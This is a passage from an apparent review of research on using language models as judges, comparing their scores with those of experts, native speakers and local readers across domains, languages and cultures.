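The judges matched people much better, with an average correlation of 0.51 between the scores the two groups gave the models. This understates the match because the human ratings were noisy. On verbosity, for example, the human ratings had a reliability of 0.31, so even a perfect judge would correlate with them at only about √0.31 = 0.56, and the judges reached 0.53. The judges did worst on deference, which includes staying within the request and withholding opinions, with 0.25 out of a possible 0.56.

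This study defined verbosity as disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers of help, not length alone. Yet the model judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras attributes the gap to the judges' reliance on length. Noise in people's ratings could explain much of it, since correcting for their reliability raises the human correlation to 0.79 (0.44/0.56). A judge that follows word count this closely may still mistake a long answer with no padding for a verbose one. Evaluators can check for this by including some long answers in which every sentence is necessary.

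### Dietitians, psychologists and laypeople

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's preferences with those of ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group read 25 requests in its own field and chose the better of two answers to each, one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5. Twenty laypeople later did the same task, ten in each field. In a second condition, the prompt told GPT-4 to act as an expert.

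| Agreement | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and laypeople | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and laypeople | 76% | 76% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

If each answer won about half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and GPT-4's agreement with the psychologists would correspond to a kappa of only 0.20. GPT-4 agreed more with laypeople. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this may be because developers train models mostly on laypeople's preferences. An evaluator who compares a model's scores for medical answers with crowdworkers' scores could therefore find high agreement, even if doctors would agree with the model less.

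The sample is small. GPT-4's percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be if each were the share of matches in 25 requests. If so, the expert prompt changed the result for one request in each field. Results for separate qualities such as clarity seem to come from about ten questions each.

The written explanations are more informative about appropriateness. GPT-4 tended to equate clarity with detail, while the experts wanted simple language and only as much information as the client could use. One psychologist preferred a short list of symptoms because a longer one might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another objected to an answer that named a likely diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, calling it "Like harmful, bad". GPT-4 often missed such harms and repeated details from the answer as reasons for its choice. But like the experts, it preferred answers that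 referred people to a professional.

GPT-4 is an old judge, and newer models may detect more of these problems. But in the safety study, the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to overlook missing warnings, so using a better model may not be enough.

### Grading with an expert's rubric

Judges do better when experts have already written down what to look for. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five models against expert scores on four benchmarks. These were PERSUADE (school essays), HarmBench (answers to harmful requests), BioTAQ (answers to specialised biology questions) and TwistDNA (records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier).

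The measure is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', as a share of the scale. GPT-4.1's error of 0.098 on HarmBench means that it was off by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. These are the errors when the judge received the rubric in a single prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | Range of all five models | Non-expert people | Baseline judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.134 | 0.119–0.136 | 0.159 | 0.286 |
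| BioTAQ | 0.120 | 0.120–0.263 | 0.187 | – |
| TwistDNA | 0.038 | 0.038–0.105 | – | 0.129 |
| HarmBench | 0.098 | 0.098–0.146 | – | 0.346 |

The report's main result is that this method reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weak baseline judges. The baseline for TwistDNA was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and the baseline for HarmBench was Prometheus, a specialised grader built on a much older model.

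Whether an error counts as low also depends on how much the experts' scores vary. On TwistDNA, four models had exactly the same error, 0.188, when they used automatically optimised prompts, probably because they gave every record the same score. A judge that ignored the records could therefore still have an error below 0.2.

The comparison with people involved only three non-experts on each of two benchmarks. GPT-4.1 did slightly better than them on the essays. Its lead on the biology questions was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences between graders. Grading 47 essays cost about $0.19 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with one person.

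More elaborate methods usually did worse. Splitting the HarmBench rubric into weighted sub-criteria raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.235, and having a model rewrite the rubric raised it to 0.436. Weaker models sometimes did better with a simpler task. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology questions, for example, fell from 0.263 to 0.155 when it checked one item at a time.

These results are compatible with the poor agreement on diet and mental health. In the biology test, doctoral-level biologists had written a list of up to 22 required items for each question, so the judge mostly had to find those items in the answer. HealthBench also relies on physicians' criteria. GPT-4 had no such list when it chose between two pieces of dietary advice.

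### Questions the judge cannot answer

A reference answer can also supply expert knowledge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge depends on such an answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each. In one, a woman leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to work out how the lease affects her accounts for 2023.

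The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year. It covers nine months of 2023, so the expense for that year is $7,875. An answer that gives the $3,000 she paid could sound just as professional, and a judge without knowledge of the accounting rule may accept it.

The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each answer right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges, choosing between one right and one wrong answer. The table shows Cohen's kappa with the human verdicts for three of them. It separates questions that the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong:

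| Judge | Its own result on the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

All three judges did poorly without a human reference on questions they couldn't answer themselves. On such questions, even the small Qwen model did better with a human reference than GPT-4o did without one.

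These results also qualify the early finding that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes in grading mathematics when it wrote its own reference answer first. A judge's own answer helps when it is right, but a wrong one can make the grading worse. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

To test directly how a wrong reference affects judges, people introduced errors into correct references. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa in marking single answers was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. A reference for an unrelated question did little harm (0.50). Kappa rose to 0.61 with GPT-4o references that people had verified and to 0.69 with human-written ones, a difference within the margins of error. Experts can therefore save time by checking a model's reference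 answers instead of writing their own.

The judges in this study are old, and current ones can answer many more financial questions. But a benchmark for the strongest models needs questions that those models often get wrong, and a judge of similar ability will get many of them wrong too. Before using a judge, an evaluator can have it answer a sample of the questions and ask an expert to mark its answers. For the kinds of questions it gets wrong, the judge needs a verified reference answer to grade against.

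Short factual answers are easy to grade against a correct reference. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge that had the correct answers agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of answers to questions with one correct answer and 99.3% of answers to questions with several.

Legal answers leave more room for disagreement. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The raters had the official answers and the relevant legal texts. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers, often because they were incomplete, and wrongly accepted 0.9%. It marked 62.1% of the answers correct, while the raters marked 72.0% correct. That difference is large for an evaluator deciding whether a legal assistant is ready for use, though it is safer for a judge to be too strict than too lenient.

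Agreement was worse on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that a model's grades differed substantially from those of the examining committee, which included experienced judges. A reference answer can establish which statute applies, but there may be several good ways to argue a case or advise a client. Evaluators who need to score the argument or advice should collect ratings from practitioners.

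## Scoring answers in different languages

Evaluators often use one judge for answers in many languages. To see how far they can rely on it, they can test whether it gives the same verdict when an answer is translated, and whether its verdicts match those of native speakers. A judge that gives every condolence message 4 out of 5 would pass the first test in any language but fail the second. A judge could also match native speakers closely in German but poorly in Swahili, which would make its scores for the two languages hard to compare.

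### The same answer in another language

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran the first test with five judges and 25 languages. They used only the reference answers from five datasets that have the same questions and answers in several languages, so every answer was correct. The judges marked each language version of an answer as correct or incorrect and graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu measured consistency across languages with Fleiss's kappa, treating each language as a separate rater.

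The paper gives the average kappa as about 0.3. Its detailed results are lower, averaging 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. But kappa can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same, so it makes some of these judges look more erratic than they were. If a judge accepts a share a of the answers, two languages would agree by chance a² + (1 − a)² of the time. The last column below uses this formula to convert kappa back into raw agreement:

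| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Fleiss's kappa | Agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, translations | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama have almost the same kappa, even though GPT-3.5 nearly always gave the same verdict in two languages and Llama often did not. The test also can't distinguish an accurate judge from a lenient one, because it contains no wrong answers.

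Verdicts were less consistent for low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models. On questions about a passage, the kappa (agreement beyond chance) between a judge's English verdicts and its German or Spanish ones was 0.30 to 0.61. On mathematics, the kappa between Llama's English and Telugu verdicts was 0.002. Kappa can be low when a judge rarely marks answers "incorrect", but that is unlikely to explain this result because Llama accepted only 64% of the correct mathematics answers overall.

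### Agreement with native speakers

The second test requires people who speak the language, and many researchers skip it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 conference papers that used a judge in multilingual settings. Ten never compared the judge with human verdicts or other reference labels. Of those ten, eight made no check at all and two, including Fu and Liu's, measured only consistency. The other 23 made the comparison in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. For example, one team built a judge for dialogues in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

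The gap matters most in low-resource languages. Few models can write or judge well in them, so the model used as a judge is more likely to be scoring its own output. Such self-scoring was a large source of bias in the Bemba translation tests.

The review also summarises a 2024 study by Watts and colleagues, who compared GPT-4 with human raters on open-ended questions in ten Indian languages. Their average agreement (kappa) was 0.49 for pairwise scoring and 0.31 for direct scoring of single answers. Pairwise agreement was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, and agreement on direct scores was lowest in Bengali and Odia. Yet the leaderboards based on human and GPT-4 verdicts had a Kendall's tau of 0.76. If there were no ties, the two leaderboards put 88% of the pairs of models in the same order.

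A leaderboard can be right when many single verdicts are wrong, because errors that favour no particular model tend to cancel out. Suppose native speakers compare answers by models A and B to 100 questions, and a judge gets 30 of the verdicts wrong:

| | Wins for A | Wins for B |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 65 | 35 |
| Judge, wrong equally often on both groups | 56 | 44 |
| Judge, wrong only where people preferred A | 35 | 65 |

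In the second row, the judge reverses 30% of A's wins and 30% of B's. A's lead shrinks from 30 wins to 12, but A still comes first. In the third row, the judge makes just as many mistakes but puts B first. This could happen if A wrote idiomatic Bengali and the judge preferred B's stiffer, more English phrasing.

Evenly spread errors are still a problem when two models are close. If native speakers preferred model A in 52 of 100 cases, the same judge would reduce A's lead from 4 wins to 1.6, which chance could easily reverse. A good leaderboard also doesn't make single verdicts reliable enough to decide, for example, which Bengali answers a chatbot may show to users.

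According to the same review, a large 2025 comparison by Kocmi and colleagues similarly found that the bigger judges ranked models well on open-ended writing and summaries, but their scores for individual answers agreed only moderately or poorly with people's scores.

Agreement can be much higher when the question is simple and annotators have written guidelines. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) gave annotators the judge's safety policy and had them score 100 answers in each language. The judge and annotators agreed on whether an answer was safe with a kappa of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) found a lower average of 0.63 across South Asian languages, with GPT-4o labelling each answer as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous.

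These results do not carry over to every language. In *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test in African languages, model judges and people agreed on 80% of answers in Swahili but on fewer than 60% in Yorùbá and Igbo. The results also do not carry over to other tasks, since Bengali was among the languages with the worst results in the study of open-ended answers.

### Joint tests by government institutes

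The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI safety institutes and other government offices, has compared judges with people in two multilingual exercises. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the first, which covered ten languages. Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, responded to requests involving privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A third model and human annotators then assessed whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. They disagreed this often:

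| Language | Disagreement between judge and people |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili (Swahili), Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The amount of training text doesn't explain this order, because Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. Differences between the tests may explain part of the order. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the teams tested them, and the Cantonese test didn't include any. Most languages also had few annotators, and Farsi had only one, so one person's strictness could affect the result.

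The French figures suggest that the published rates may mix disagreements about acceptability with disagreements about refusals. The judge model and human raters disagreed about acceptability in only 3% of cases, but about refusals in 8% of cases on two of the three datasets.

Low disagreement can also overstate how well a judge scores answers. Averaged over languages, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. A judge that accepted every answer would therefore have disagreed with people about 21% of the time, only slightly more than the real judge did in Japanese.

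The judge and the annotator disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the answer as factual and noted its warning, while the annotator rejected it because giving such detail seemed like an endorsement of the test.

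Some errors were specific to a language. Farsi refusals often start with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt refusal would be impolite, and the judge missed refusals that came later in the answer. Adding examples of indirect refusals to the judge's prompt might help.

The second exercise tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. A large closed judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. A smaller open judge, which officially supports only English, disagreed on 23% to 41%. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

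Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had been among the best languages in the first exercise, so a judge that works for chat answers in one language may not work for agents in the same language. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter. Lowering all their scores by the same amount to correct for leniency would therefore make the Mandarin scores less accurate.

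### Planted errors in four languages

Where native speakers are hard to find, an evaluator can damage good answers and check whether the judge picks the originals over the damaged versions. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) used this method to test a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The damage included cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names and repeating sentences. The judge compared each pair in both orders.

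| Language | Chose the original | Same choice in both orders | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 0.714 |
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 0.700 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 0.550 |

The reliability score combines accuracy and consistency, then reduces the result for position bias:

R = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × |position bias|)

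Position bias here is how much more often the original wins when it comes first. For Swahili it was −0.08, so R = (0.396 + 0.192) × 0.936 = 0.550. The full formula also penalises a judge that prefers more than half of the padded answers, but this judge never did.

Swahili scored 16 points below Hindi, which is 23% lower, not 23 points lower as KC describes it. The evidence is thin because the 200 judgments in each language came from only ten original answers, and each language had its own ten.

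The damage may also be more severe in some languages than in others. One method removes capitalised words, among others, but the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters. Still, this kind of test takes little effort, and a judge that misses such crude damage in a language is unlikely to detect subtler faults. A judge could pass the test and still be unable to recognise natural or polite Swahili.

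### Translation, prompts and multilingual judges

Judges tend to do best in English, so evaluators often translate answers into English before scoring them. Another option is to leave the answer in its own language but write the judge's instructions in English. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested both in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, which compared nine prompting methods across four open judges and 27 languages.

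Most of the study has no human scores to compare with. The exception outside English is a set of 12,565 machine translations involving 11 African languages. These are the Spearman correlations between the judges' scores and people's for four of the methods:

| Method | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions, judge acts as an expert translator | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
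| English instructions, with a note about the answer's language | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| Instructions in the answer's language | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| Translation into English first | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

Translating first gave the lowest correlation of the four for every judge except Aya. But each judge had to translate the text itself, so it may have misread the original. The criteria also included fluency and terminology, and an English version hides mistakes in both. Translation may work better when the only question is whether an answer is factually correct, or when a stronger system does the translating.

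The best language for the instructions depended on the judge. Gemma's scores matched people's scores better when the instructions were in the answer's language, while Aya's matched much worse. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so bad translations may explain part of Aya's result. English instructions that give the judge an expert role are a reasonable starting point, because they were best or nearly best for all four judges.

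The language of the instructions also changed the scores. Compared with a basic English prompt, translated instructions raised the average score Gemma gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya's by 0.32. For Yorùbá, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points. Two teams could therefore use the same judge on the same Yorùbá texts and publish very different scores if only one of them translated the instructions.

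A judge trained on many languages is not necessarily better. In Fu and Liu's tests, Aya Expanse, which was trained this way, had an average kappa of 0.27 for yes-or-no verdicts, the same as Qwen's and below GPT-4o's 0.34. Larger versions of Qwen were not consistently better than smaller ones.

The review of multilingual judging describes Hercule, a set of small Llama models trained to judge answers in six languages, including Bengali, Telugu and Urdu. They usually did better than much larger models without such training, and judges trained for a single language did better than one trained for all six. But the Hercule models' correlations with human scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.78, so each language still needs its own check.

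Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote of three open judges. They compare the vote with the least consistent of the three judges, and the vote was usually more consistent. It was more consistent than the most consistent judge in only two of ten comparisons.

Combining a judge's verdicts across languages by vote can lower accuracy. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports that voting raised a judge's accuracy by about one percentage point on four of six datasets, but lowered it on the other two, from 58.6% to 49.0% and from 67.0% to 50.4%. If a judge is right in English and wrong in most other languages, the vote replaces its correct verdict with a wrong one.

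## Detecting cultural errors

A judge may read Bengali or Indonesian well and still miss cultural errors that a local reader notices at once. In the safety study described earlier, judges agreed poorly with one another about whether an answer considered the user's culture, but nobody had labelled those answers by hand. Several studies from 2026 compare judges with local readers.

### Thin and thick errors

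The anthropologist Clifford Geertz popularised the term "thick description" in 1973. A thin description records what someone did, and a thick one also explains what it meant to the people involved. For example, a quick movement of one eyelid may be a twitch or a wink. In 2025, Rida Qadri and colleagues applied the idea to AI, arguing that a text or picture can be factually plausible and still seem wrong to people from the culture it shows.

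*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in model-written texts, gives two examples. In a story set in Bangladesh, the character is in a coffee shop, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. A story set in Indonesia presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Bangladesh has coffee shops and jasmine smells sweet, so a fact-checker would not catch either error.

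The benchmark sorts cultural and language errors into seven categories:

| Type | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | Explicit language error | The Indonesian term for soybeans where the text means soy milk |
| Thin | Cultural inaccuracy | A degree course that the named Indonesian university does not offer |
| Thick | Implicit language error | "Nailed it!" as encouragement for Korean students |
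| Thick | Incoherence | Making traditional snacks in an educational garden where every other activity is farming |
| Thick | Wrong specificity | Treating Islamic study as a synonym for religious activities in general |
| Thick | Wrong connotation | The scent of jasmine as a sign of peace |
| Thick | Missing context | A list of Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism and Confucianism |

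The line between thin and thick errors is not sharp. The omission from the list of religions counts as thick, although anyone could check the list against the six religions that Indonesia officially recognises. The researchers labelled some examples by hand, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then assigned most of the categories. On a sample of 191 errors, agreement between Gemini and a person had a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.59 between two people. Results for a single category are therefore approximate.

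### A benchmark of 7,470 errors

The benchmark contains 1,050 responses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. The responses are stories, creative ideas and practical advice of up to 400 words, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. Each country has 150 responses in English, and each except the United States has another 150 in its main language. Another model then corrected the grammar so that surface mistakes would not dominate.

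Forty-four native speakers took part, 14 from Bangladesh and ten from each of the other countries. They worked in two stages:

1. Two native speakers read each response independently. They highlighted every passage that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong and explained the problem. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same.
2. The native speakers then checked the highlighted passages. Each annotator checked the other's findings, and both checked the models' findings. An error stayed in the benchmark only if everyone who checked it agreed.

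This produced 7,470 error spans (passages containing an error), or about seven per response. Thick errors make up 40.5% of them.

A judge taking the test reads the responses and lists the passages it considers wrong. To decide whether it has found a known error, the team compares the words in the two passages:

overlap = number of words in both passages / number of words in either passage

An overlap above 0.2 counts as a match. Suppose an annotator highlighted "coffee shop near the bus stand" and the judge highlighted "a small coffee shop". The passages share two of their eight distinct words, so the overlap is 0.25 and the judge gets credit. If the annotator had highlighted a 15-word sentence and the judge had highlighted only "coffee shop" within it, the overlap would be 0.13, too low to match.

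The team chose a setting of 0.2 because its results agreed best with Gemma 4 31B's verdicts on whether two annotations described the same problem. Even at that setting, the average F1 between the two methods was 0.79, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes are matching errors.

### What the judges found and missed

These are the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
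|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Even the best judge missed almost half of the errors, and more than half of the passages it flagged matched no known error.

In a second test, judges received one sentence at a time, along with the full response, and decided whether that sentence contained an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro again did best, with an F1 of 0.57. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 85% of sentences correctly but found only 24% of those with errors. The published figures imply that about 18% of sentences contain an error, so a judge that marked every sentence as error-free would be right about 82% of the time.

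Recall was highest for thin errors. The table gives the range across the six judges with the best F1 on each test:

| Category | Recall when marking passages | Recall when judging sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit language error | 0.36–0.72 | 0.31–0.65 |
| Cultural inaccuracy | 0.38–0.69 | 0.25–0.60 |
| Wrong connotation | 0.25–0.55 | – |
| Wrong specificity | 0.28–0.47 | – |
| Missing context | 0.19–0.31 | 0.10–0.31 |

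Missing context may look harder to detect than it is, because an omission has no fixed place in a text. One reader might mark the list of religions and another the paragraph's opening sentence. *JuICE* argues that the sentence test rules out such boundary problems, but a judge still has to pick the same sentence as the annotator. A fairer test for this category would ask what a response lacks and compare the explanations.

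### Errors that people found first

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 helped find the errors, and newer models from the same two developers took the top three places. These judges may have scored higher because they detect the same kinds of error as their predecessors, so the team also scored the judges only on errors that people had found. On those errors, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 0.48, and Gemma 4 31B had the highest F1, 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of 0.46 and an F1 of 0.25.

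The recall of 0.46 is useful, but the F1 of 0.25 is misleadingly low. Together they imply a precision of only 0.17, compared with 0.46 on the full benchmark. Gemini's precision drops because only the errors found by people count here. If a judge flags an error that only the models found, it is scored as a false alarm, even though two native speakers confirmed the error.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much the models contributed. On the full benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 0.55 × 7,470, or about 4,100 errors, and a precision of 0.46 means that it flagged about 8,900 passages. If people found G errors, then

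F1 = 2 × 0.46G / (8,900 + G) = 0.25

which gives a G of about 3,300. Two native speakers per response had therefore found a little under half of the errors that they accepted once someone pointed them out. Finding cultural errors is hard for people too, and *JuICE* has no human score for comparison. The natural one would be the share of one annotator's errors that the other found unaided.

Annotators also accepted the models' findings more often than one another's. Averaged over the seven sets of responses, they accepted about 89% of each model's findings and 76% of the other annotator's. One reason may be that the models flagged more thin errors, which are easier to confirm. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the annotators' findings, compared with 39.1% of Gemini's and 24.0% of GPT's. A model's fluent explanation may also have persuaded some annotators that a harmless passage was wrong.

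A precision of 0.46 probably understates how often a judge's flags are reasonable. The benchmark does not list every error, so some of the unmatched flags would probably have passed the same check. An evaluator can estimate a judge's true precision by showing a sample of its unmatched flags to local readers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the best score, also rewrote the explanations in the annotations, adjusted the passage boundaries and merged duplicates. The researchers checked 200 rewritten annotations and found added details in only two, so the rewriting probably had little effect on the meaning. The adjustments could still have moved some boundaries closer to where Gemini would put them.

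### Fact-checking, better instructions and local models

Earlier benchmarks test cultural knowledge by checking facts or norms, and *JuICE* applies both methods to its responses. In the norm check, a model decides whether a response agrees with a documented norm. Responses that passed still contained 6.1 errors on average, compared with 8.6 in those that failed. One response about Korean desserts passed because it fitted the norm that garlic bread in Korea is often sweet, but it also said that Korean bakeries put black garlic in chocolate truffles and ice cream, which Korean annotators did not recognise.

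The second method extracts factual claims and looks for evidence. Its F1 was 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. Wikipedia had no entry for many true claims, so the method wrongly flagged them as errors. With Google Search, the method missed errors because the results supported many claims that a response had used wrongly. For example, one text correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective sorrow but presented it as mourning for the dead, which is far too narrow.

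Giving the judge definitions and examples of each error category helps it notice more errors. Gemma 4 31B's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39 with this longer prompt, but its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52. Its F1 rose from 0.431 to 0.441, which is less than F1 usually varies between differently worded prompts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, recall of thick cultural errors rose by 12 percentage points, while overall F1 fell slightly. The longer prompt is worth using when local readers will check the flags, because they can discard false alarms but won't see the errors the judge missed.

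The choice of examples matters. When the prompt contained examples of thin errors only, Gemma's recall fell in four of the five thick categories.

Models built for a particular region did not do better. On Indonesian responses, an Indonesian model based on Gemma 2 had an F1 of 0.15, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5.5. On Korean responses, the Korean model EXAONE 4.5 scored 0.24, compared with 0.48 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The regional models are much smaller, so the comparison does not show that local training is useless.

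Evidence on which language suits judges best is mixed. In the same benchmark, judges found a larger share of thick errors in English texts about Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh than in texts in the local languages, although the English and local-language texts contained different errors. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) reports the opposite tendency for story ratings. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.7 to 0.9 for stories in Indonesian, Chinese and Modern Standard Arabic, but for English stories about the same cultures, the correlations were moderate at best and sometimes negative. The paper suggests that local expressions lose nuance in English, so people's own ratings vary more.

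### Stories for five African communities

Many evaluators ask a judge for one overall score instead of a list of errors. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, tested this kind of scoring with 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. The stories were for Hausa readers in Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo readers in Kenya, AmaXhosa readers in South Africa and Xichangana readers in Mozambique. Members of each community scored how well the stories fitted their culture, from 0 to 100. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, scored the stories on the same scale, using both the text and the images.

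| Community | Raters | Agreement between raters (ICC) | Judges' correlation with people | Judges' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 | Small differences in both directions |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 | Closest to people's |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 | Two judges 14–16 points too low |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 | 35–45 points too high |
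| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 | – |

The judges were good at telling better Luo stories from worse ones, but none of their scores for AmaXhosa stories correlated significantly with the human ratings after correction for multiple tests. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the AmaXhosa result. Even if one rater has a reliability of only 0.6, the average of two has a reliability of 0.75, and a perfect judge could reach a correlation of √0.75, or about 0.87. But there were only about 40 stories per community, so an observed correlation of 0.40 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

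For the Xichangana stories, the size of the judges' scores is a bigger problem than the correlation. People gave the stories an average of 24.5, with little variation for a judge to match, while the judges gave scores in the 60s. A developer who released every story the judges scored above 50 would publish many that the community considered poor.

Discussions with the raters suggest why. The Xichangana stories were in fluent Portuguese, but one rater noticed verb forms typical of Brazil. Another objected to a patient wearing a hat during a hospital consultation, which is disrespectful in the local culture. Others found no cultural markers. A judge that rewards fluent, inoffensive writing would give such stories high scores.

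Raters in other communities also found errors. Stories for Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa readers included *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, and one story presented the AmaXhosa dance *umxhentso* as a dish. One AmaXhosa rater described another text as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

### Fluent answers about Igbo culture

Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, separated language from content. They wrote 296 questions with native speakers of Igbo, a language of about 30 million people in Nigeria. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. An Igbo linguist scored models' open-ended answers to 59 of the questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1,238 of the same answers. Both used a scale from 0 to 2 for four criteria:

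| Criterion | What it measures | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | Correct and readable language | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic proficiency | Fit with the situation | 0.26 |
| Epistemic fidelity | Truth of the cultural content | Below 0.115 |
| Representational richness | Depth of the cultural content | Below 0.115 |

The judge scored content too high. On pragmatic proficiency, it ranked the answers nearly as the linguist did (Spearman correlation of 0.88) but scored them 0.79 points higher on average.

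The kappas probably overstate the contrast between language and content. Some small models repeated words or produced nonsense when the question was in Igbo. A judge can easily tell such output from fluent text, which raises agreement on language even if the judge misses subtle mistakes in Igbo. On content, the linguist rated almost no answers fully correct, which makes those kappas hard to interpret.

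The linguist also gave each answer the same score for richness as for fidelity. Uzor and colleagues explain that a false account can't be a rich one, but in practice this leaves the study with only one measure of content. Only one person scored the answers on it, so the study can't show whether another Igbo speaker would have been as strict.

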